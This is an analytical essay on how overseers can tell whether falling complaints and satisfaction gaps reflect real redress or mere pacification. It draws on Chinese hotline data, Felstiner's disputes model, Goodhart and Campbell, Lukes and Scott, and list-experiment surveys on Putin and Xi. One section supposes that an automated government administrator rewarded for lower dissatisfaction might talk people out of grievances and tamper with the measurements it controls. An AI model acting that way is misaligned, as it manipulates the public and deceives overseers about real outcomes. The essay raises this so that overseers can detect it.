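# How to Tell Whether Falling Dissatisfaction Reflects Redress or Pacification

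## Why a fall in dissatisfaction can have several causes

Governments often judge their work by how dissatisfied people are with it. They run satisfaction surveys, count complaints and sometimes note the tone of those complaints. These measures improve when officials fix what people complain about, but also when people calm down, lose hope, become afraid or cannot get through by phone. Anyone who has to judge performance by these measures must tell these cases apart. This could be a legislature, an auditor, a court, a senior official or the developer of an AI system that administers for a government. Below, "overseer" refers to any of them.

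Most Chinese cities run a complaints hotline on the number 12345. In Yinchuan, capital of the Ningxia region in the north-west, the operators also wrote down each caller's mood. Over a little more than three months they logged 81,124 callers (88 per cent) as "mild", 5,864 as "gloomy", 4,885 as "irritated" and 541 as "out of control", according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens' Emotions*. Wang Qian, a supervisor at the call centre, told state media that the high share of mild callers reflected residents' satisfaction with the hotline.

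She may well have been right about the hotline. Yinchuan's smart-city command centre (银川市智慧城市管理指挥中心), which runs it, reports that it ranked fifth among 335 cities in 2018 for service quality and answering rate. But the mild callers were still calling to complain. A calm caller may expect help, may have stopped expecting any, or may see no reason to shout at an operator who did not cause the problem. The share of mild callers can also rise without any problem being fixed. If all the irritated and out-of-control callers had stopped calling, it would have risen from 88 to 93 per cent. Shared bicycles blocking the pavements drew nearly 800 complaints and only one caller "out of control", but the callers' restraint does not show whether the pavements were cleared.

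### A simple accounting model

People go through several steps before a problem becomes an entry in a complaints register, and some drop out at each one. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call these steps naming, blaming and claiming. A person recognises that an experience has harmed them, holds somebody responsible, and then asks that party for a remedy. In one of their examples, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of the work. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. Felstiner and colleagues argue that most of those who drop out do so early, before any institution hears of the problem.

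Naming and blaming can be run together as one step, and a last step added, in which an office writes the complaint down. That gives a simple model:

recorded complaints = grievances × share felt as grievances × share voiced × share recorded

A grievance here is a condition or decision that gives someone grounds for complaint, whether or not they complain. (Felstiner and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a harm that the sufferer already blames on somebody. In their vocabulary the shipyard workers had no grievance until they blamed the employer or the manufacturer. In the vocabulary used here they had one all along.)

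Suppose a city has 1,000 problems that warrant complaint. Residents feel 80 per cent of them as grievances and voice half of those, and the city records every complaint. Its register then shows 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 400 complaints. Halving the number of problems, or the share felt, voiced or recorded, would reduce that to 200.

| What happened | Grievances | Share felt | Share voiced | Share recorded | Complaints on file |
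|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 400 |
| The city repairs half the problems | 500 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Half of those who minded stop minding | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Half of those who would have complained keep quiet | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Operators log every second complaint | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 |

Only the repairs are redress, but in every case an overseer sees complaints fall from 400 one year to 200 the next. Causes can also combine, sometimes moving complaints and grievances in opposite directions. If grievances grow to 1,250 while the share voiced falls to 0.2, the register again shows 200, so complaints have halved even though grievances have risen by a quarter. If grievances fall to 750 and the repairs encourage people to voice three quarters of them, complaints rise to 450. A single series gives one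 equation with four unknowns, however carefully it is collected.

The last three factors do change on their own in practice. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme about a woman who had won damages after police strip-searched her over a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. The broadcast made women readier to speak about searches that had already happened. An official in Huaibei, a mining city in Anhui province, told *China City News* reporter Diao in May 2026 that the city's hotline had removed its recorded menu so that callers reach a person at once. Such a change would probably bring more complaints even if nothing in the city had got worse. As for recording, Sixth Tone cites a study of 313 city hotlines in which nobody answered in 58 cities.

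The factors also affect one another. In City News Service's *No Voice Too Small* (2025), a Shanghai resident describes wanting to complain about a helicopter over his suburb. He first looked through earlier reports, found no similar complaint from the area, and wondered whether he was "the lone griper". He rang anyway, but others in his place would be put off by the lack of complaints, and the next person to look would find none either.

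Complaints sometimes fall because there are fewer problems. Before the school examinations, officials in Jingzhou, in Hubei province, used past complaints to predict noise and traffic jams around the exam halls and warned the education and police departments. In Zhang (2026), *一条热线听民意 万千数据解民忧*, a newspaper interview, the deputy head of the city's data centre says that complaints of that kind then fell markedly. Prevention is the natural explanation, since the warnings went to agencies that could reduce the noise. Noise readings from outside the exam halls would have settled the question, but the complaint count alone cannot, because parents might also have been too preoccupied to complain that week.

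Further evidence therefore helps an overseer to the extent that it measures one factor separately from the rest. An inspector can measure grievances by counting broken street lamps, without asking how anybody feels. Comparing the telephone exchange's log with the complaints register gives the share of complaints that were recorded. The share of grievances that people feel is the hardest to measure, because asking people about their symptoms may itself make them notice that they are ill, a difficulty Felstiner and colleagues liken to the uncertainty principle in physics. A second satisfaction score adds very little if it comes from people who have passed through the same steps as the complainants, however many of them answer.

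### Redress, pacification and some hard cases

Redress means correcting the condition complained of or compensating for it. Pacification means lowering felt, voiced or recorded dissatisfaction while the grievance remains. Neither depends on motive. A well-meaning operator who talks a caller out of a valid complaint has pacified her, and a city that neglects its switchboard can pacify thousands of callers because their complaints go unrecorded.

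Both definitions depend on someone being able to say what counts as a grievance, which is easy for a burst water main but harder for a planning decision. Felstiner and colleagues accept that anyone who wants to count injuries nobody has yet perceived must start by "choosing someone's definition of what is injurious". An overseer has to make that choice too, preferably before looking at the figures.

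Suppose a resident complains that the water company has doubled her bill by mistake. An official shows her the meter readings, which are correct, and she sees that she used twice as much water. Her complaint goes away although nobody has repaired anything, but this is not pacification, because she had no real grievance. The model therefore has to include people like her. Suppose 100 residents mistakenly feel wronged, in addition to the 800 who feel wronged with good cause. Half of these 900 complain, so the register shows 450 complaints. That number falls to 400 if true explanations satisfy all 100 who were mistaken, or if false explanations satisfy 100 of the other 800. To know which has happened, somebody must check the explanations against the meter. A true explanation can also pacify. Suppose a landlord accurately tells a tenant that plumbers are scarce this month, and she stops complaining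 although the pipe still leaks. He has pacified her, because she was not mistaken about the leak and he has not fixed it.

Satisfaction scores can also mislead when an agency rejects a claim on its merits. Suppose it refuses an applicant a benefit because his income is above the limit, and gives him its reasons. If the facts and the rule are as stated, and the rule is defensible, there is nothing to redress, but he may still be angry. Felstiner and colleagues observe that the end of one dispute can start a new grievance, since a decision may label one party "a loser or a liar". An agency that decides correctly can therefore have worse satisfaction scores than one that flatters everybody. If the refusal was wrong, well-written reasons may pacify the applicant by discouraging him from appealing. The reasons are still useful because a reviewer can test them.

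Compensation without repair is redress by definition, but only for the person compensated. If a city pays a driver for a wheel broken in a pothole but leaves the hole, the next driver can have the same grievance. Felstiner and colleagues describe product-liability cases in which some victims want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but the courts award only money, so a demand for safety ends in a private payment. An overseer can count the payment as redress for the loss it covers but should go on counting the defect. The size of the payment also matters, and a claimant's consent is poor evidence that it is enough. Felstiner and colleagues note that victims of job discrimination often want the job or nothing at first but later become willing to settle for money, possibly because of "delay, frustration, and despair." Someone who settles for those reasons may do so partly because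 the money compensates them and partly because they are exhausted.

Measured dissatisfaction can also fall because people give up complaining. If the problem has gone away in the meantime, nothing is left to redress, but if it persists, the fall is a clear case of pacification and is easy to miss. In April 2021, when a two-day fault disrupted the service, the transport hotline in Changzhou, in eastern China, received 9,420 calls and answered 7,657. The city's transport command centre (常州市交通运输指挥中心) gives an answering rate of 84.58 per cent in its monthly report, *常州96196交通服务热线月报* (2021), but this excludes 367 callers who hung up. Including them lowers the rate to 81.3 per cent. The report also puts customer satisfaction at 97.84 per cent and calls it good, although the people behind the 1,763 unanswered calls can hardly have rated how the operators dealt with them. Surveys that ask people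 directly about past disputes recover some of these cases, but not all. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* warns that accurate and complete recollections are especially hard to get from people who avoided a dispute or "lumped" it, meaning that they put up with the loss.

### What happens when the figure becomes a target

So far the figures have merely been ambiguous. Matters get worse once somebody's budget or promotion depends on them.

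Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, noticed a version of this in central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart's law first appeared in one of his papers for a Sydney conference that July, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is Strathern's 1997 restatement.

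In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He also makes a point that the popular version leaves out. Authorities often want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may ignore manipulation that they notice. An overseer who has promised the public fewer complaints has the same incentive to ignore manipulation of the complaint figures.

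Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, made a stronger claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example from policing shows both effects of what is now called Campbell's law. Where superiors judged police departments by the proportion of crimes solved, officers could leave citizens' complaints unrecorded, or delay recording them until they had solved the case. This was hard to check because there was no independent record of the complaints. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.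 Campbell expected opinion surveys to be distorted from both sides too, and thought residents of politically organised neighbourhoods would exaggerate their complaints once they knew what the survey was for.

In the model, the effect of the two laws depends on what it costs to lower each factor. Because the factors multiply, cutting any one by a tenth cuts recorded complaints by a tenth. A target on recorded complaints therefore gives equal credit for each cut, and an administrator short of money will begin with the factor that costs least to lower. Suppose the city's 1,000 grievances are damp flats and each repair costs £2,000. Halving complaints by repairing flats costs £1 million, while halving them by leaving call-centre vacancies unfilled saves money. This happens even without bad intent if several managers each try what they can afford and keep whatever reduces recorded complaints.

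Such targets do not necessarily fail. Where repair is the cheapest option, as with a dead bulb in a street lamp, the target encourages repair, and the warnings in Jingzhou may have cost very little. Campbell thought some official statistics, such as the American cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively free of distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

### When conversation becomes cheap

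It has always been possible to talk people out of their grievances. Felstiner and colleagues describe lawyers who "cool out" clients with consumer complaints by persuading them that the matter is trivial, hopeless, or more trouble than it is worth. But this takes a professional's time for every client, and public hotlines have little time to spare. Shanghai's hotline takes over 12 million calls a year. If those calls averaged 126 seconds, as they do in Changzhou, they would take 420,000 hours. Talking patiently with each caller for twenty minutes would take 4 million hours, or more than 2,000 full-time staff, and a city is unlikely to hire that many people just to make callers feel better.

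An automated administrator that can hold millions of conversations at once removes that limit. Asphalt still costs about as much as before, but the price of a long, attentive, personally tailored conversation falls towards zero. The cheapest factor to lower may then become the share of grievances that people feel, or the share they voice. How well such conversations would work is an empirical question, but the incentive to try them depends only on relative cost. If developers reward the system for lower dissatisfaction, that incentive exists even if they never intended it.

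An automated system that answers at once and writes everything down raises the shares of grievances that are voiced and recorded, so complaints should go up. Automation may also make redress easier where the grievance is an administrative error, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a misfiled form, which software can correct in seconds. The danger of pacification is greatest where fixing the problem takes labour and materials but closing the complaint takes only a reply.

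At the call centre in Yinchuan, the operator who judged the caller's mood had no part in repairing the road, and other staff analysed the records. An automated administrator, by contrast, might hold the conversation, rate the caller's mood, decide whether the call counts as a complaint and close the file. Beijing's hotline has already piloted a robot that rings people back to ask whether they are satisfied, China Daily reported in December 2024. A system that does all of this partly controls the share felt, the share voiced and the share recorded, as well as the evidence about each. It could therefore engage in what machine-learning researchers call measurement tampering, which means making measurements show a good result that has not occurred.

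## Whether acceptance by the governed is evidence of fair treatment

The simplest way to judge how a government treats people is to see whether they object. An overseer who does this assumes that people with a grievance know they have one and will say so. American political scientists argued about this assumption in the 1960s and 1970s while studying who held power in American cities.

Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, by recording who got their way when people disagreed about important decisions, such as urban renewal. He concluded that any dissatisfied group was almost certain to find a spokesman among the politicians. Nelson Polsby, who defended this method, argued that researchers should treat agreement between social classes as harmony of interests. Otherwise, a researcher could dismiss any inconvenient evidence by saying people were mistaken about their own good. Peter Bachrach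 and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can keep complaints off the political agenda. But they too held that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree.

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, a book he first published in 1974, argues that both sides stopped too early. The most effective use of power, in his view, is to prevent conflict from arising at all. People may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, because they think it natural, or because they believe God ordained it, and power can shape each of these beliefs. Anyone who treats the absence of complaint as genuine agreement has ruled out manipulated agreement by definition. (Lukes uses "grievance" for something people feel, so where he writes of power preventing grievances, the model above has power lowering the share felt.)

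Lukes reports a serious argument by Adam Przeworski for trusting acceptance. Przeworski held that wage-earners consent to capitalism because they can improve their material position within it, and that they stop consenting beyond certain limits. He thought that a few people can be deluded, but not a whole population indefinitely. If so, acceptance that lasts for decades is some evidence that people get something in return. Lukes agrees that this kind of consent explains much of the stability of any economic system. But a tenant who puts up with damp because the rent is low may have made a fair bargain, or may have no other landlord to rent from. And an overseer usually has to judge a year or two of figures, and large numbers of people can certainly be wrong for that long.

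### What people would otherwise have done

Lukes's argument would be useless if it applied to every population that doesn't complain, so he requires what he calls a relevant counterfactual, a claim about what people would have thought or done if the power in question had not been at work. This is easy to establish in an open conflict. If residents want a park and the council builds a road, we know the residents would have chosen the park. When nobody objects, the researcher has to give grounds for expecting that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and show how somebody prevented it.

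His main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did so only in 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas Gary had been built by US Steel and owed its prosperity to the company. US Steel hardly intervened in the matter. For years its reputation was enough to stop anyone raising the subject, and when activists did raise it, executives agreed that pollution was terrible and did nothing. "If only there had been a fight," one activist recalled, "then something might have been accomplished!" An overseer who judged the two cities' air in 1948 by how much residents objected might have concluded that Gary's was cleaner.

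Two cities are a small sample, and these two also differed in party organisation. Gary had a strong party and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance, so either the party or the company could explain Gary's delay. Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties also tended to keep it from becoming an issue, except where industry was thought powerful, where they helped it become one. These findings make the explanation more credible than the two cities alone could.

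A harder problem is that people in Gary may have kept quiet because they feared for their jobs. Lukes says that residents would obviously rather not be poisoned, provided that clean air would not mean unemployment. In his later chapters he argues that steelworkers who had to trade clean air against jobs had an interest in nationwide pollution controls, so that no town would lose business by acting alone. He may be right, but comparing Gary with East Chicago cannot show it, because neither city had the option of nationwide controls.

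John Gaventa (1982), in *Power and Powerlessness*, studied Clear Fork Valley, in the central Appalachian coalfield on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, over a long period. *Extending Gaventa*, a conference paper about the book, describes how a multinational company, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal. Gaventa drew on Lukes to ask why people in such an unequal place were quiet for long periods and rebelled at other times. Following one valley has an advantage over comparing two cities, as Crenson did, because the place and much of its culture stay the same while relations with the company change. If the same community is quiet under tight control and defiant when control loosens, a placid local character cannot explain the quiet.

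Gaventa still argues against such explanations. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2019), he criticises commentators who attribute the region's support for Donald Trump to its culture, and says they overlook widespread resistance there, past and present. He has since returned to the valley with Gabe Schwartzman for a book on what happens to power as the coal economy ends. A conference session, *Authors Meet Critics* (2025), discussed the book before publication. The end of mining should be a good test of his approach, because people who no longer depend on a mine have less reason to keep quiet about it. The test is imperfect, though, because those competing for the few jobs left may be more careful than before.

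### When the pressure lifts

These studies all use the same test, which is to watch what people do when the power over them weakens. Lukes takes the idea partly from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who thought that a subordinate group could profess a view of the world borrowed from its rulers but show a different one in its actions. Gramsci's example was the enormous loss the Church suffered when the French Revolution cut it off from the faithful. Lukes adds the example of how Czechs reacted when the authorities relaxed their control in 1968.

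Such upheavals are rare, so Lukes also looks at what people do in ordinary times when they get a chance to leave a subordinate position. One example is the Indian caste system, which many outsiders thought even those at the bottom accepted. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that a low caste could rise within a generation or two, and often did, by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rituals, although this was forbidden in theory. One could reply that people who try to rise within a hierarchy have accepted it. Lukes thinks the behaviour still contradicts the official belief that caste is fixed at birth, but he puts more weight on the mass conversions of Untouchables to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which promised equality. The converts are harder to describe as content with the hierarchy, since they tried to leave it altogether.

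Lukes says evidence of this kind is never conclusive. New objections are also more informative than continued silence. If people begin to object once it is safe, their earlier silence was probably not consent. If they stay silent, they may be content, they may not believe it is safe, or they may have kept habits formed over years of subordination. New complaints can still mislead, because whatever made it safe to object may also have created new problems or raised people's expectations.

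An overseer can deal with the last difficulty by asking when each problem began. Suppose tenants of a large landlord make 20 complaints about damp in a year. A new law then forbids landlords to evict people for complaining, and the next year there are 120. If inspectors find that 90 of these concern damp that predates the law, at least 90 grievances existed when the register showed 20 complaints. The Chicago women who called a television station about police strip searches were reporting old grievances of this kind.

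The number of pressures also matters, because removing one at a time can make frightened people look contented. Lukes points out that two powers can each be enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose a tenant keeps quiet because her landlord might evict her and her employer, a friend of the landlord, might dismiss her. If a law then bans eviction, she still keeps quiet because she could lose her job, and an overseer who sees no new complaints may conclude that she never had any.

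### What it means for power to produce acceptance

The philosopher Bernard Williams encountered the same problem when he asked what makes a state legitimate. In his account, a state that claims authority over people, rather than merely overpowering them, owes each of them a justification. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) adds what he calls the critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance. He thought the principle was sound, but said the difficulty was deciding what "produced by" means.

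If Williams's principle excludes any acceptance that the state has helped cause, it is useless. Most states run schools, and most schools teach children something favourable about the state, so hardly any citizen's acceptance would count. If the principle excludes only acceptance under direct threat, it misses people whom a regime has indoctrinated, and these were the people Williams had in mind. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, says Williams addresses this problem by asking whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. This is close to Lukes's test, and an overseer can sometimes observe the answer.

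Even without force, people may accept a decision because the body that made it is their only source of information about it. The customer in the previous section accepted a doubled water bill after an official showed her the meter. The company caused her to accept the bill, but anyone else who read the meter would have told her the same. If the company had kept the meter locked away and read out a number, her acceptance would be much weaker evidence, even if the number was correct. A workable reading of "produced" would therefore cover acceptance that depends on a threat or on claims people cannot check because the power in question controls the means of checking. It would leave out acceptance that survives an independent check.

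Williams describes something like this in whole societies. When critics attack the myths that support a hierarchical state, and information arrives from outside, the state may be able to survive only through more open coercion. An overseer can look for signs of this, such as a government arresting people who repeat an unflattering report. Such arrests are a reason to doubt that people who accepted the government earlier would still have done so after learning what the report said, though a nervous government may also overreact to a handful of critics. Williams also says that liberals recognise free speech partly because citizens and others need to know whether the state is meeting its obligation to justify itself.

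Discounting people's acceptance does not show that anyone has wronged them. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the critical theory principle tests how people came by their beliefs, and that people can fail this test without being dominated. The customer with the locked meter may have an accurate bill, but her acceptance gives the overseer no evidence either way.

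An overseer also doesn't always need to know where acceptance came from. Jon Elster, a social theorist, argued that people trim their desires to fit what they can get, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. He thought this happened inside the person, and doubted that rulers could bring it about on purpose. Lukes answers that Elster gives no good reason why they couldn't, and that power can shape desires without anyone intending it. Their dispute matters much more for deciding whom to blame than for telling redress from pacification. If a tenant stops minding a leak, the leak is still there no matter who changed her mind.

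### Reassurance without resources

Lukes and Williams wrote mainly about beliefs that take years to form. Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, was interested in a quicker process. His *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) objects to explanations that rest on the public's "apathy", because nobody can observe that state of mind. One can observe quiescence, which means people not acting. They may be quiescent because they do not care, because they think action futile, or because they are satisfied. Edelman distinguishes satisfied people who have received resources, such as goods or the freedom to do something, from those who have received symbols suggesting that the government has dealt with a threat to them.

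His main examples came from the regulation of business, where the two kinds of satisfaction tend to go to different people. Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) quotes a passage from his later book in which one type of group is small and well organised, has precise information, and wants specific, tangible resources. The blog post contrasts these insiders with the unorganised mass of the public. Suppose a city sets up a clean air board after protests about smoke. Factory managers read its rules closely and negotiate over each permit, while most residents hear that there is now a board and stop protesting, whether or not the air improves.

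Edelman's distinction is useful to an overseer because a symbol usually refers to a condition that can be checked. A clean air board implies cleaner air, so the overseer can measure the air and does not have to decide what residents ought to want, because their protests have already shown what they do want. But sometimes people want the symbol itself. A family whose relative died in police custody may want an official admission of fault more than money, and a sincere admission would then be part of the redress. The overseer has to go back to the original complaint to see whether people asked for recognition, a change in some condition, or both, because even a well-worded apology for smoke does not give people the clean air they asked for.

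### The objection that quiet people are careful

James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied peasant resistance, thought that theories like Lukes's underrate the people they describe. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he drew on evidence about slaves, serfs, untouchables, colonial subjects and prisoners. These people feigned respect in front of their masters, which Scott called the public transcript. They expressed mockery and anger among themselves, in slave quarters, taverns or secret religious meetings, and he called this the hidden transcript. They also expressed some of it in disguised form, through rumours, songs and folk tales. On this view, anyone who relies on official records will think people consented when they were only being careful.

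Scott also argued against the weaker claim that oppressed people resign themselves to an order that seems inevitable. He noted that slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always failed, so if they misjudged their position, they were too hopeful. He allowed for exceptions where people can expect to move up in that order themselves, or where they have no place at all to talk freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps.

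Lukes accepts much of this evidence but not the general conclusion. Scott took most of his cases from societies where the coercion was obvious. People are probably less likely to believe in a social order that openly uses force against them, so his cases are weak evidence about places where power is milder and harder to see. When there is no record of what people said in private, Scott advises reading their compliance as tactical, but that means assuming the answer. Lukes also thinks the same people could both pretend and believe, perhaps about different things. Scott conceded that Gaventa's study of the Appalachian valley supported the idea that people there had come to accept their subordination.

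The evidence does not favour Scott or Lukes everywhere, but silence is a poor sign of fair treatment on either account. The two accounts call for different remedies. People who hold back their grievances out of caution may speak once they have a safe way to do it. Survey researchers try to provide one with techniques such as the list experiment, which hides each person's answer from the interviewer. A safer channel will not help people who have come to believe that their treatment is normal, because they will give the same answer in private as in public. A large gap between public and private answers therefore points to caution. A small gap is harder to interpret, because people may not trust the promise of secrecy.

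### The objection of paternalism

The other main objection is that when people say they are content, there is no clear reason to believe an observer who says power has misled them. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) quotes David West's complaint that Lukes, in trying to free people from domination, ends up with a view that justifies "paternalistic interventions in people's lives". Lukes quotes a harsher critic, Colin Hay, who pictured an academic looking down from his ivory tower at people he takes for dupes. The worry is also practical, because governments have often claimed to know people's real interests better than the people did. Lukes acknowledges that some communist parties did so dogmatically.

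Lukes first answered that the people concerned must identify their own interests by choosing under conditions in which they are relatively free of the power in question. Ted Benton replied that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to decide which conditions count as free enough, how much of the old power has to go, and whether some third party has begun to influence people instead. As part of his later answer, Lukes cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference they had once thought good. He adds that the example is convincing only if nobody in the groups was pressing the women to say they had changed their minds.

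Lukes also says that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. That may be acceptable in social science, but an overseer with power over budgets or appointments could then choose whichever account of people's interests supported the verdict they wanted. Lukes does better when he restates false consciousness as the result of a power to mislead, for instance through censorship or disinformation. An overseer can show that an office gave out false information without claiming to know how anyone should live.

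Several of the tests already described avoid the problem in a similar way. Asking complainants when a problem began, once it is safe to complain, relies on their own judgement that it was a problem. Comparing people's public and private answers uses only what they say themselves. If a person stops accepting a decision after an adviser with no stake in the matter explains it, the new judgement is her own. Crenson's comparison comes close to this standard because the people of East Chicago themselves showed that a polluted steel city might want clean air, but it still depends on the assumption that Gary's residents were like them in the ways that matter. Lukes's claim that Gary's steelworkers had an interest in national pollution controls, by contrast, depends on a view of their real interests, even if that view is sensible.

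None of these tests will always give an answer. Lukes mentions fundamentalist Christians who refuse a life-saving medical treatment because they believe it violates God's will. Some of them would still refuse in private, after hearing all the facts, with nobody to fear. An overseer who still wants to call them wronged has to defend a view of what is good for them, and should do so openly.

Most cases that reach a government office are less difficult, because the office can make an offer. If a tenant says that she does not mind her leaking pipe, the city can offer to repair it for free. A tenant who accepts probably did have a use for the repair, whatever she said before. Since people take many things because they are free, the city could offer a sample of tenants either the repair or the £2,000 it would cost. Tenants who choose the repair have shown that it matters more to them than the money.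 Those who choose the money are harder to interpret, because they may not mind the leak or may be short of cash. The pipe should stay on the city's list either way.

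## What surveys and experiments show about stated satisfaction

A tenant who tells a surveyor that she does not mind her leaking pipe may be hiding what she thinks. If she means it, an overseer still needs to know whether she got something worth having or someone persuaded her not to mind. Survey researchers have worked for more than seventy years on ways to tell whether people mean what they say. Psychologists, working mostly separately, have studied what makes people sincerely satisfied with decisions and found that a good outcome is only part of it.

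### How a list experiment works

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view that differs from the one held in private. Political scientists most often measure it with the list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in her 1984 dissertation. In a list experiment, the researcher never asks anyone about the sensitive matter on its own.

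Suppose a city wants to know how many tenants are satisfied with its housing office, and surveys 1,000 of them. The researcher splits them at random into two groups of 500. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each tenant says how many are true of them, but not which. The other group sees the same three statements plus "I am satisfied with the housing office", and again gives only a number. Since chance alone decided who saw which list, any difference in the average answer should come from the added statement:

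share satisfied = average count on the longer list − average count on the shorter list

If the averages are 1.9 and 1.3, the difference of 0.6 gives an estimate of 60 per cent. If 80 per cent say they are satisfied when asked directly, the 20-point gap suggests that about a fifth of tenants say they are satisfied when they are not.

The subtraction works only if people count the sensitive statement honestly and its presence does not change how they count the others. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) call these assumptions "no liars" and "no design effects" in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. The list must also hide each person's answer to the sensitive statement. A tenant who sees four statements and answers "none" reveals that she is not satisfied, so a frightened tenant may say "one" instead. This floor effect makes the estimate of satisfaction too high.

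### Putin's popularity, measured twice

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used lists to check whether Russians were lying to pollsters about supporting their president. The Levada Center, an independent Russian polling firm, put the questions to about 1,600 people in January 2015 and again in March. Respondents said only how many politicians on a list they supported. One list had three party leaders of the day, with or without Putin, and another had Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, with or without Putin. In January, the list of party leaders averaged 1.92 with Putin and 1.11 without him, which implies that 81 per cent supported him. When asked directly, 86 per cent said they did. The other lists gave 79 or 80 per cent, so most of his support looked sincere.

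Floor effects could have hidden some opponents. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2015), a memo on the same surveys, calculates the worst case. In January, 33 to 37 per cent of those who saw Putin's name said they supported exactly one person on the list. If all of them actually supported nobody but were afraid to say so, his support would fall to between 44 and 47 per cent. Frye and colleagues found it implausible that most of them were lying, but the calculation shows how much the method depends on respondents' trust.

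They also worried about the opposite error, that the list could understate support for Putin and so make sincere supporters look like frightened ones. People may undercount when a list is longer, or the added name may make the others look worse by comparison. They tested this with a placebo list that added Fidel Castro, because Russians have no obvious reason to lie about him. Support for Castro was 60 per cent when people were asked directly and 51 per cent on the list, a gap as large as Putin's.

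The placebo mattered much more when the researchers repeated their work. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys from late 2020 to June 2022, a period when Russia arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and invaded Ukraine. The gaps for Putin had grown to around 20 points. Without the placebo, they would have suggested that fear was now hiding a great deal of opposition.

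| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from a list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79% and 81% | 7 and 5 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% | 23 and 19 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
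| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

But the lists also lowered ratings by 22 points for Castro and for Brezhnev, who had been dead for almost forty years. Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had been the Communist Party's presidential candidate, lost 12 points. If fear explained all of Putin's drop, Russians would have to be about as afraid of criticising Castro. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some concealment.

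Subtracting the placebo gap from Putin's gap in June 2022 leaves 7 points of possible concealment, but the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way. The subtraction also assumes that the lists undercounted both men equally, which nobody has shown.

Some people may have hidden their support for Navalny, even though direct questions and lists gave similar figures. In three experiments in early 2021, between 20 and 22 per cent of people said directly that they supported him, and the lists gave 21, 15 and 23 per cent. If those lists missed as many of his supporters as another list missed of Grudinin's, his real support was nearer 30 per cent. Frye and colleagues make the same point but don't give a figure.

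### A larger gap in China

In June and November 2020 a market research firm ran two online surveys in China, each with about 2,000 people, matched to the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94 per cent said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the list method put support at between 65 and 70 per cent. Agreement that China's system of government is best was more than 85 per cent when people were asked directly and just over half with the list method. The researchers concluded that people overstate their support by more than 25 points on average. They treated even the list figures as upper limits, since people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either.

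Undercounting on the lists may have produced part of those gaps. The Chinese lists used statements rather than politicians' names, a format Frye and colleagues also tried. In Russia in June 2022, a list of statements about things like reading newspapers and being satisfied with one's income lowered measured support for Putin by 29 points, and a similar list lowered Castro's by 31. If Chinese respondents undercounted as badly, that might account for the gaps entirely, without any concealment. They may not have, because they were a different population and answered online, while the Russians were interviewed in person.

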